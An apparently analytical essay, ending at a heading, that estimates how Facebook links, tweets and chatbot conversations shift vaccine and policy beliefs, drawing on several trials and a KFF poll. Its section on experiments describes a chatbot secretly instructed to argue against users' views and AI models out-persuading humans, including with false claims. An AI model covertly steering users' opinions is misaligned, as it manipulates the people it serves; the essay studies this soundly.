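School records showed American vaccination coverage falling, but not how much any one influence contributed. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand started instead with one possible influence, the links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021, and estimated how many people it had deterred from vaccination. Theirs is the fullest attempt to quantify an influence that reached millions of people but had only a small effect on each.

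They reasoned that a post has a large effect only if many people see it and it changes what some of them do. In its simplest form, the calculation is

average change per user = sum over all links of (views × effect of one view) ÷ number of users.

Facebook could supply the views. The effects had to come from experiments.

### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and said before and afterwards how willing they were to be vaccinated. Seeing one false claim lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect was similar across age groups and political parties but varied a lot from claim to claim.

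The other experiment tested 90 widely shared articles on 10,122 people. Separate raters scored each headline on how surprising, plausible and familiar it was, which party it favoured, and whether it made the vaccine sound harmful or helpful. Only the last score consistently predicted the effect on intentions. Headlines from mainstream and disreputable outlets did not differ significantly in their effect. True and false headlines did not differ significantly either, once the researchers had allowed for how harmful they made the vaccine sound.

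That finding let the researchers go beyond the 130 headlines they had tested. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that they used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links, then combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had viewed the link. These were the vaccine links from January to March 2021 that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. Together they had 2.7 billion views, or about 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users.

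CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the two main estimates:

| Type of link | Views | Estimated change in vaccination intentions, per US user |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation | 8.7 million | −0.05 percentage points |
| Not flagged, but sceptical of the vaccine | hundreds of millions | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links therefore had about 46 times the effect of the flagged ones. A rough calculation supports the smaller estimate. The flagged links got 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or one view for every 27 people, and 1.5 points divided by 27 is about 0.06. Even if each flagged link had been three times as persuasive, their total effect would have been below 0.2 points.

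### How a true story can do more harm than a false one

Suppose a platform has 10 million users and carries two posts, with these invented numbers:

| Post | People who see it | Effect on each viewer's chance of vaccinating | Vaccinations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about microchips | 50,000 | −5 points | 2,500 |
| True but alarming headline | 4 million | −0.5 points | 20,000 |

The false post is ten times as persuasive as the headline, but the headline reaches 80 times as many people and so leads to eight times as many missed vaccinations. Deleting the false post would prevent only a ninth of the missed vaccinations caused by the two together.

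The most-viewed link in the Facebook data was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline called the doctor "healthy" and said the CDC was looking into the death. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline never open the story. If the headline lowered intentions to get vaccinated by only half a point among those who saw it, its total effect was more than twice that of all the flagged links combined.

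False posts also had a small effect because Facebook was already limiting their spread by demoting flagged posts. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Facebook could safely stop demoting them.

Researchers disagree about whether the *Tribune* story was misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, uses it as a leading example because the headline implied a cause that nobody had established. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, objects to defining the word so broadly, according to Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024). The label doesn't change the arithmetic, but it matters for what a platform should do. The doctor had died and the CDC was investigating, and newspapers must be able to report possible side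 effects before an investigation ends.

In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand argue that much of the disagreement over how serious misinformation is comes down to definitions. Outright fake news is rare, but misleading stories with huge audiences are not, and fact-checking misses most of them. They suggest more careful headlines and notes from other users that add context. Both measures would leave the story up, which is reasonable when the report is true.

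### Whether the effects add up

Each participant in the experiments saw one post. The 233 million Facebook users viewed sceptical posts hundreds of millions of times, an average of roughly one to four views each, and heavy users must have seen many more. van der Linden and colleagues report that repetition makes a claim more believable, with the largest increases in the first few exposures. If a first headline lowered someone's chance of vaccinating by 1 point, and each further headline had half the effect of the one before, four headlines would lower it by about 1.9 points, rather than the 4 points that simple addition would give.

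The error could also go the other way, because a tenth story about a death may persuade someone who dismissed the first nine. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) compares long exposure to water dripping on a rock, where no single drop has a measurable effect, and warns that randomised trials are poorly suited to studying such exposure. *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (2025) handles this uncertainty by simulating two extremes, one where a single exposure is enough to misinform a person and one where people are highly resilient. A trial that randomly assigned people to see one, three or ten headlines would be more informative.

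Survey participants also pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed, many of whom barely notice a headline that Facebook counts as viewed. That would make the estimate too high. But the data covered only links, not videos, photos or text posts, so the total influence of sceptical content on Facebook could be larger.

Prediction errors matter more here than in an ordinary survey. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of links, but a consistent error grows with the number of views. If the model overstated the effect of every view by a tenth of a percentage point, 500 million views would wrongly add half a million people to the estimated number deterred from vaccination.

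### From intentions to vaccinations

The experiments measured what people said they would do. A fall of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million fewer people intending to be vaccinated. Allen and colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content, a figure Allen calls a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). It implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations.

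According to the Pulitzer Center article, the estimate was possible because good data already existed on how intentions translate into behaviour. But people with stronger and weaker intentions usually differ in other ways too, such as whom they trust, so someone whose survey answer drops slightly after one headline may not behave like either group. In several studies by Thomas Wood, a political scientist at Ohio State University, correcting people's false beliefs generally did not change what they did, including whether they got vaccinated. Direct evidence is scarce, and the same article cites a review of 759 misinformation studies, fewer than 1% of which looked at later behaviour.

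The best evidence that media coverage can reduce actual vaccination comes from Italy, in a setting closer to Britain's MMR scare. A study cited by van der Linden and colleagues found that coverage of the false link between MMR and autism lowered childhood immunisation rates there. It was a natural experiment without random assignment, but it measured vaccinations instead of intentions.

Nobody knows how long the effect of a headline lasts, because participants answered straight after reading it. Many American adults could not yet get the vaccine in January 2021, so a doubt that faded within weeks might have done no harm. A longer-lasting doubt might have delayed a vaccination without preventing it, so some of the 3 million may have been vaccinated later in the year.

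Timing also affects how easily people change their minds. The National Academies report cites an experiment from September 2020 in which false claims lowered people's intentions to take a COVID-19 vaccine. In another experiment it cites, from June 2021, after six months of vaccinations, false headlines did not lower them. People seem easiest to influence when they are first forming an opinion. Most adults formed their opinion of the measles vaccine long ago, but every year new parents have to think about it for the first time.

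Even an effect much smaller than the estimate would matter for measles. Three million people is about 1.3% of Facebook's US users. Assuming an R0 of 12 and a vaccine that is 97% effective, R would rise from 0.94 to about 1.09 if measles coverage fell from 95% by 1.3 percentage points and stayed there long enough for the whole population to have the lower coverage. A drop half that size would still bring R slightly above 1.

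An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Nyhan expects the harm from misinformation to be concentrated among people who consume a lot of it. A hundred people who each become 1 percentage point less likely to vaccinate lower coverage by as much as one person who refuses outright. But if people who refuse know one another, their children can form a cluster like the one in Minnesota.

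### Whether people would have read it anyway

The figure of 3 million compares what happened with a world in which Facebook users never saw the sceptical links. But the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* had published the article about the doctor's death before the *Tribune* story spread, and people could also have heard the news on television or from a friend. If half of the people put off by the links would have been put off by another source anyway, removing the links from Facebook would have saved only half as many vaccinations.

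Removing posts can also leave similar ones in place. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) found that after Facebook tightened its rules on vaccine misinformation, prohibited claims of vaccine harm still circulated and calls for political action made up a larger share of the discussion, especially in Facebook groups. The estimate by Allen and colleagues is therefore better read as the influence that passed through Facebook than as the influence Facebook could have prevented.

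The figure also leaves out the effect of links that encouraged vaccination. Many of the 2.7 billion views must have been of such links, and a full account of Facebook's influence would subtract their effect.

### What happened when researchers used vaccination records

A study of Twitter used actual vaccination rates in US counties from February to August 2021, rather than people's intentions to get vaccinated. In the first version of *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) traced 26 million tweets to particular counties, and a program classified 2.2 million of them as anti-vaccine. They estimated each county's exposure from the number of anti-vaccine tweets in other counties and how often its users retweeted people there.

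Their model extends the standard equations for an epidemic by dividing susceptible people into those willing to be vaccinated and those unwilling. Willing people become unwilling at the rate

γ = γₚ + γₑE,

where E is the county's recent exposure to anti-vaccine tweets, γₑ is the effect of each unit of exposure, and γₚ covers every other cause. If vaccination slowed more in counties with more exposure, the fitted value of γₑ would be above zero, and it was.

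From this, Bollenbacher and colleagues first estimated that the tweets had led about 750,000 people to refuse vaccination, with a 95% credible interval of 572,000 to 926,000. In the journal version of the study (2026), the estimate is about 14,000. The estimated number of deaths fell from at least 430 to at least 8.

Revising an estimate before publication is normal, but a revision this large is reason for caution. The first interval was narrow, and the later figure fell far outside it. The interval covered only the uncertainty that remained after the researchers had chosen their model and data, and those choices affected the estimate far more. The estimate of 3 million for Facebook could change just as much under different assumptions about repeated views or intentions.

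The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Twitter had fewer users, and the sceptical Facebook links included mainstream news that the Twitter study did not set out to count. Also, comparing counties can reveal an influence only if it differs between them. If a story discouraged the same share of people from vaccinating in every county, its effect would be included in γₚ, along with every other national cause. The same would happen with a chatbot that people used equally in every county.

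### Applying the method to chatbots

A developer that checked its chatbot's answers only for false claims and broken rules would repeat the mistake of looking only at flagged posts. A parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine is safe might get an accurate answer that starts with four rare side effects and mentions the dangers of measles only at the end. If the pattern from the headline experiments holds for conversations, it would be better to measure how harmful an answer makes the vaccine sound than whether it contains an error.

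Vaccines do have side effects, and a parent who asks about them should get an honest answer. A chatbot trained simply to make vaccines sound safe would score well on that measure but deserve less trust. A better test is whether people understand the risks of both the vaccine and the disease more accurately after reading the answer.

Exposure to chatbot answers is harder to count than exposure to Facebook links. The 13,206 links averaged about 200,000 views each, so a prediction for one link covered many people. Chatbot conversations are private, and no two are the same. Researchers would have to take a random sample, sort the answers into types and estimate how common each type is. If a tenth of the answers in a sample of 2,000 vaccine conversations were one-sided, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to be useful, but only developers have the conversations.

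Users also affect what the chatbot writes. A parent who already distrusts vaccines asks different questions from one who wants to know the date of the next dose, and may get more alarming answers, so testing typical answers on paid volunteers would not show how the chatbot's answers affect the parents who prompted them.

Like a widely shared headline, a chatbot can push many people in the same direction, because the same model writes all the answers. If an update makes those answers dwell slightly more on side effects, the change reaches every parent who asks, and the small effects don't cancel out as they might across thousands of unrelated articles. An update could just as easily make the answers more reassuring.

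The effect of one conversation may be the hardest number to obtain. If a million parents a year discussed MMR with a chatbot, an average effect of half a percentage point would mean 5,000 more or fewer vaccinated children. A trial with as much random variation as the one by Velez and colleagues would need about 150,000 participants to reliably detect an effect that small.

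## Experiments on what AI conversations do to beliefs

In a randomised trial, chance decides who talks to the AI, so if the groups' beliefs then differ by more than luck can explain, the conversation must be the cause. Two such trials tested chatbots that encouraged parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Their results seem at first to conflict on whether this works.

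### Two vaccine chatbots

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not had it or had unknown vaccination status. They randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One saw no message, one spent at least three minutes on government health material, and two spent at least three minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination. GPT-4o used its usual long style with one group and short, conversational messages with the other. Parents then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year.

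The table shows how much each group's answers differed from those of the group that saw no message, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary from person to person). The follow-up figures come from ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

| Group | Straight afterwards (95% interval) | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
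| Government material | 0.53 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | none detected | none detected |
| Chatbot, conversational | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) | 0.11 | none detected |

The government material raised intentions by 13.5 points on the 100-point scale at first, but the effect had fallen to 5.9 points after 45 days. The conversational chatbot's small effect at 15 days is doubtful, because the researchers' preliminary paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), analysed 930 parents and found no effect of either chatbot by that point.

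No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message. This is limited evidence of no effect, because only 671 parents, or about 170 per group, remained in the preliminary analysis at 45 days. If 5% of parents would have vaccinated anyway, a comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only an increase of at least about 9 percentage points. But the chatbots also did not make parents more likely to click on a link to book a vaccination at a pharmacy.

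*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from China. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15. Parents in half of the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the others received only the usual local vaccine promotion. By the end, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to have done so (95% interval 2.48 to 5.97).

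Most of that difference was in appointments. In the chatbot group, 75 parents had booked and 17 daughters had been vaccinated, compared with 24 and 1 in the other group. The vaccination rates were 1.3% and 0.1%, respectively. The wait for the most popular version of the vaccine could be half a year or more. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents' reports for appointments.

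The chatbot had no detectable effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine, and willingness fell slightly in both groups. However, 49.1% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of those without it. More than 70% of parents were willing to vaccinate at the start, so the chatbot seems mainly to have helped willing parents act. Parents could use it to find out where to go and how to book. Coordinators also sent them the link every four days, and these reminders alone may have produced part of the effect.

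The trials therefore tested different things. Sehgal and colleagues studied reluctant parents, whose average rating beforehand was about 27 out of 100, and compared a few minutes of persuasion with a good leaflet. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." Hou and colleagues offered practical help for two weeks and compared it with almost nothing. The American-led trial was too small to detect a rise in vaccination of 1.2 points, the increase in the Chinese trial.

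Anyone monitoring only attitudes would have misread both trials. Surveying people right after their conversations with GPT-4o, they would have had reason to expect vaccination to rise, but researchers found no rise 45 days later. Surveying the Chinese parents, they would have seen no gain in willingness from the chatbot, although nearly four times as many parents with the chatbot as without it vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment.

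### Open argument and quiet influence

Harmful influence is more likely to resemble the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested than a conversation whose purpose is obvious. To compare the two, they randomly split 3,160 people into three groups after four weeks of getting used to the platform. One group spent eight weeks with the covert chatbot, which quietly argued against their view of universal basic income. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

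Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 changed by about 1 percentage point with the quiet argument, which could be chance, and by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) with the open conversation.

The quiet chatbot had few chances to argue, raising basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations.

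But the argument's rarity explains only part of the gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never encountered the argument, the estimated effect doubled to 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the argument encountered it 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more.

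Timing also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the survey immediately after it, whereas the quiet argument might have come weeks before. The effect was 0.099 among people whose chats offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades within days. The ratio of 21 to 1 probably exaggerates how much more effective an open argument is in the long run.

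Velez and colleagues also asked about basic income every week to see whether small effects added up. The weekly estimates stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 and showed no clear rise. This is a weak test of accumulation because the average participant encountered the argument only two or three times.

The experiment may overstate or understate how much a chatbot could shift opinion in ordinary use. Few Americans hold firm views on basic income, which should make them easier to persuade. The researchers also paid participants to have ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of participants had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform to create more openings for it. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study, and the chatbot had instructions to be discreet. A company could have its chatbot argue harder,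 or train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to.

Users of the covert chatbot rated it 0.12 standard deviations more biased than users of the ordinary one rated theirs, a difference more than three times the change in their views on basic income. They were also less willing to keep using it. A developer that regularly asked users whether its chatbot seemed biased might therefore notice a problem before it showed up in any opinion poll.

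### Stronger persuasion, and what is left of it after ten months

AI is now better than trained people at deliberate persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. On British policy questions, AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, canvassers who had raised money for Save the Children increased donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

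The AI's advantage came largely from writing more. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive and, as with the Facebook headlines, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

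Much of this influence wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

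Starting opinions and the choice of model also affect the size of the shift. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a chat of about six minutes moved support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, much less than the shift on basic income. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Taken together, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

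Conversations with AI can change how firmly people hold a view without changing the view itself. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to mark their beliefs on a slider before and after reading one AI answer. Very confident answers moved the slider but were less effective at making people change sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations made people less sure of their political opinions for up to 21 days, and that attempts to make them more sure failed. A yes-or-no poll on whether vaccines are safe would miss the change in parents who still say yes but with less conviction. The four-point scale in the British surveys of mothers could pick up some of that change.

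### How small effects could build up

All these trials measure only the AI's influence on the person. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) also consider people's influence on the AI. Developers train models on what people write, so a model can learn a belief from its users and repeat it to them. A user who takes the answer as independent evidence is counting their own opinion twice.

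In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps making fresh observations, which contain random errors. The people talk only to the AI, which combines their estimates and sends the result back. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. What happens depends on

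(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this value is 1 or less, everyone's private errors cancel out and the group converges on the truth, but the probability of that is zero if the value is more than 1.

The reason is much the same as for an outbreak. Suppose the AI sends out one unit of confidence. Each person adds λ₂ of it to their own and reports back, and the AI takes in λ₁ of each report, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units return. This recycled confidence dies away if that number is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. When it grows, genuine observations still arrive only at a steady rate, so early errors count for more and more, and later evidence can no longer correct them.

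If the AI adds up its users' confidence, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold with 100 people, and much smaller weights would be enough with a billion. If it averages their confidence instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows. The theorem also doesn't predict how wrong the group will be. A mistake that most people share from the start is more dangerous than independent errors. When many people make independent errors, their early average is already close to the truth, so they could lock in an answer that is only slightly off.

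They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing people with different opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme. This shows the loop can work among language models, which may defer to an expert far more readily than people do.

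For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster when a new model version, trained on more recent human writing, replaces an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could study.

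The other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The records also show what people wrote about, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed and even weaker evidence of whether those beliefs were false.

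He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, instead simulated AI accounts joining an online discussion among 200 simulated people and arguing against the majority view on abortion. Five or 20 accounts had no visible effect, but 40 did. When the researchers removed 80 accounts after 10 of the 50 rounds, opinion mostly returned to where it would have been without them, but when they removed them after 30 rounds, much of the shift remained. If real discussions behaved like this, a campaign could cause a lasting shift in opinion and end before anyone measured its effect.

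The threshold of 40 should be treated with caution. In another run, a single AI account among 50 simulated people raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone could see its posts. A popular chatbot is more like that one visible account than like many obscure ones. The results also varied widely by topic, with opposition rising by 33.2 points on capitalism and 0.5 on feminism. All the simulated people were language models, so none of these figures estimates an effect on a human population.

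A third possibility is that people get into the habit of letting AI form their beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call this "belief offloading" in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. By their definition, the person must adopt a belief because of the AI's answer, act or reason on it, and keep doing so in later situations. A parent who asks whether to delay a vaccine, delays it on the AI's advice and then treats delay as the sensible choice for the next child would meet all three conditions. The parent might also develop related beliefs, such as a general suspicion of vaccination schedules.

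If that happens often, persuasion trials could underestimate lasting effects, since people tend to stand by a belief they have acted on. But the paper is conceptual and has no data on how often it happens. The vaccine trials give the idea little support. Sehgal and colleagues found that changing parents' intentions about the HPV vaccine did not change their intentions about flu or COVID-19 vaccines, and the Chinese parents acted without becoming more confident. However, both trials involved brief contact with an unfamiliar chatbot, and offloading should be more likely with one that a person has relied on for years.

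The WildChat records are the only evidence for accumulation that comes from real people, and they do not measure belief. The other evidence consists of mathematics, simulation and argument.

### Decay against accumulation

The effects of single conversations fade. Whether repeated conversations add up depends on how fast. Suppose one conversation a month moves a belief by half a percentage point, and a share r of each effect is left a month later. After many months the total settles at

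0.5 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − r).

The table takes two values of r from experiments, assuming that effects fade at a steady rate. One comes from Velez and colleagues, who had a chatbot present social media favourably to people they had asked to discuss it, and found that 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. The other comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that 14% remained after about ten months.

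| Share left after a month | Source of the figure | Total settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | fades completely | 0.5 points |
| 48% | social media conversations | 1.0 points |
| 82% | policy conversations | 2.8 points |
| 100% | never fades | no limit, with 6 points added each year |

If effects fade at a steady rate, as this calculation assumes, accumulation would multiply a small effect by two to six and then stop. But most of the effect may instead disappear within weeks and leave a small permanent remainder. If 14% of each half-point effect stayed for good, monthly conversations would add about 0.8 points a year, or 4 points in five years, and the total would keep growing. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a single follow-up at ten months, but they could with a second one a year or two later.

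The calculation also assumes that the twentieth conversation changes beliefs as much as the first. In the basic-income experiment, people with more exposure did not change their beliefs more, which suggests that later conversations may have less effect.

Social spread could push the total up again. If each person who changes their mind changes s other minds on average, the total effect is 1/(1 − s) times the direct effect, so an s of 0.5 would double it. None of these trials measured s. Spread could even reduce the effect a trial measures, because if people with the chatbot talk to people without it, both groups move and the difference between them shrinks. Hou and colleagues warn that this may have happened between classes in the same school. Assigning whole schools or towns at random would reduce the problem but cost much more.

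The longest of these trials exposed people to a chatbot's arguments on one policy for eight weeks, and treated participants as if they did not influence one another. The feared harm would come from years of influence on many subjects, among people who talk to one another. The trials make it unlikely that one quiet campaign would quickly move opinion by a large amount, but they hardly test whether small shifts accumulate over time. For now, a monitor should expect shifts of about a point or less among users and investigate anything larger.

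For vaccination, even an effect that fades within a month can do lasting harm. A parent who reads a discouraging answer the night before an appointment may cancel it, and the child may stay unvaccinated after the doubt has passed, as many did after Britain's MMR scare. If new doubts lower coverage by half a percentage point in each birth year, after ten years coverage will be half a point lower in all ten, even though no parent's doubt lasted more than a few weeks. Surveys should therefore reach parents in the months around a child's first birthday, when the first measles dose is due. A poll of all adults would mostly reach people who are not making the decision, and any doubts they had may have faded.

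## Chatbot users and vaccine myths: what a poll can and cannot attribute to AI

Americans who often ask chatbots about their health are more likely than others to believe a myth about the MMR vaccine. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and asked whether MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Among people who used AI for health information at least once a week, 35% said this was definitely or probably true, compared with 20% of those who never did. The poll found similar gaps for social media use and, according to KFF's press release, for people without a clinician they trust.

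| Group | Lean towards the myth | Comparison group | Lean towards the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health information weekly | 35% | Never do | 20% |
| Use social media for health information weekly | 37% | Never do | 16% |
| Have no trusted clinician | 39% | Have one | 24% |

All three gaps remained statistically significant after KFF adjusted for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. But the percentages in the table are unadjusted, and the adjusted gaps could be much smaller and still be significant.

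The AI comparison leaves out about 40% of adults, who use AI for health monthly or only occasionally. Since 26% of all adults lean towards believing the myth, the share in this middle group must be about 27%. Belief therefore rises with use, which could happen because chatbots mislead people or because doubt makes people use chatbots more.

Few of these people are convinced. In KFF's full results, 4% of adults called the claim definitely true and 22% probably true. Weekly AI users were also more likely to be in what KFF calls the "mixed middle", people who accept some of four vaccine myths, reject others and are unsure about at least half. The poll may reflect uncertainty more than firm belief.

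Use of AI for health information has grown much faster than belief in the MMR myth. Between June 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults using AI this way every week rose from 13% to 20%, and the share who never used it this way fell from 63% to 41%. Belief in the myth was 24% in both June 2023 and January 2025, 25% in April 2025 and 26% in May 2026.

### Do chatbots mislead, attract doubters or stand in for doctors?

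Evidence on what chatbots tell people about vaccines is mixed. EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* reports that in a *BMJ Open* study, widely used chatbots gave problematic advice about half the time on subjects prone to misinformation, including vaccines. An answer can be problematic without repeating the autism claim, and the tests were about a year old when the study came out. *Vaccine hesitancy in Brazil* cites a more favourable test, in which researchers gave ChatGPT the 50 most common false messages about vaccines in 2023. They concluded that it could help with vaccination guidance but not replace an expert.

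The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that chatbots caused all of it. KFF asked about health information in general, and most health questions have nothing to do with vaccines. If a quarter of weekly users had ever discussed vaccines with a chatbot, those conversations would have to raise belief in the myth by 60 points among the people who had them to produce a 15-point gap on their own. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the AI's single open argument about basic income moved support by only 21 points, even though it was meant to persuade and support was measured immediately afterwards.

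Other myths don't follow AI use closely either. Weekly AI users were more likely to believe that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA, but belief in this claim fell from 30% to 24% between April 2025 and May 2026, while AI use was probably still growing. Belief that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus rose the most, from 20% in 2023 to 27%. KFF reports a link with AI use for the measles and mRNA claims but not for this one. News and politics also affect these beliefs, so these trends are only weak evidence against an effect of AI.

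Reverse causation could produce the whole gap even if the difference in behaviour were small. *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?* suggests that people sceptical of scientific publications on vaccines may turn to other sources, including chatbots. If chatbots changed nobody's mind, KFF's percentages would mean that 27% of people who lean towards the myth use AI for health every week, compared with 18% of everyone else, which is a plausible difference. In a separate KFF poll in March 2026, 36% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and someone who expects a doctor to disapprove of their doubts might well feel that way.

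Lack of regular access to care is a plausible common cause, but probably too weak to explain the gap alone. In the KFF poll from March, 18% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% said so. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* also reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care.

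Suppose 30% of weekly users have no trusted clinician, compared with 10% of people who never use AI for health. If lacking one raises belief by 15 points, the full gap in the table, then this 20-point difference accounts for 0.20 × 15 = 3 of the 15 points between the AI groups. It could account for all 15 only if every weekly user lacked a trusted clinician and every non-user had one.

Social media could account for more of the AI gap. If half of weekly AI users also got health information from social media every week, compared with 15% of AI non-users, the 21-point social media gap would contribute about 7 points. But according to KFF, social media attracts people with lower incomes, while AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education. People without a degree are more likely to believe vaccine myths, so a lack of education is a poor explanation for the AI gap.

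General distrust of medicine may be the most important factor missing from the adjustment. KFF notes that people may lack a trusted clinician because they distrust doctors, rather than because they can't see one. Such distrust could lead people both to doubt vaccines and to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. *LLMs for health* (2026), a Dutch survey, asked about willingness to use health chatbots, trust in healthcare and seven other institutions, visits to doctors and therapists, and party vote. KFF could add similar questions at little cost, along with one on whether people had ever asked a chatbot about vaccines.

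Most of the gap probably comes from differences between people who use chatbots and people who don't. Chatbot use could still account for a few points, but the poll can't show whether it does.

### A rough ceiling on the national effect

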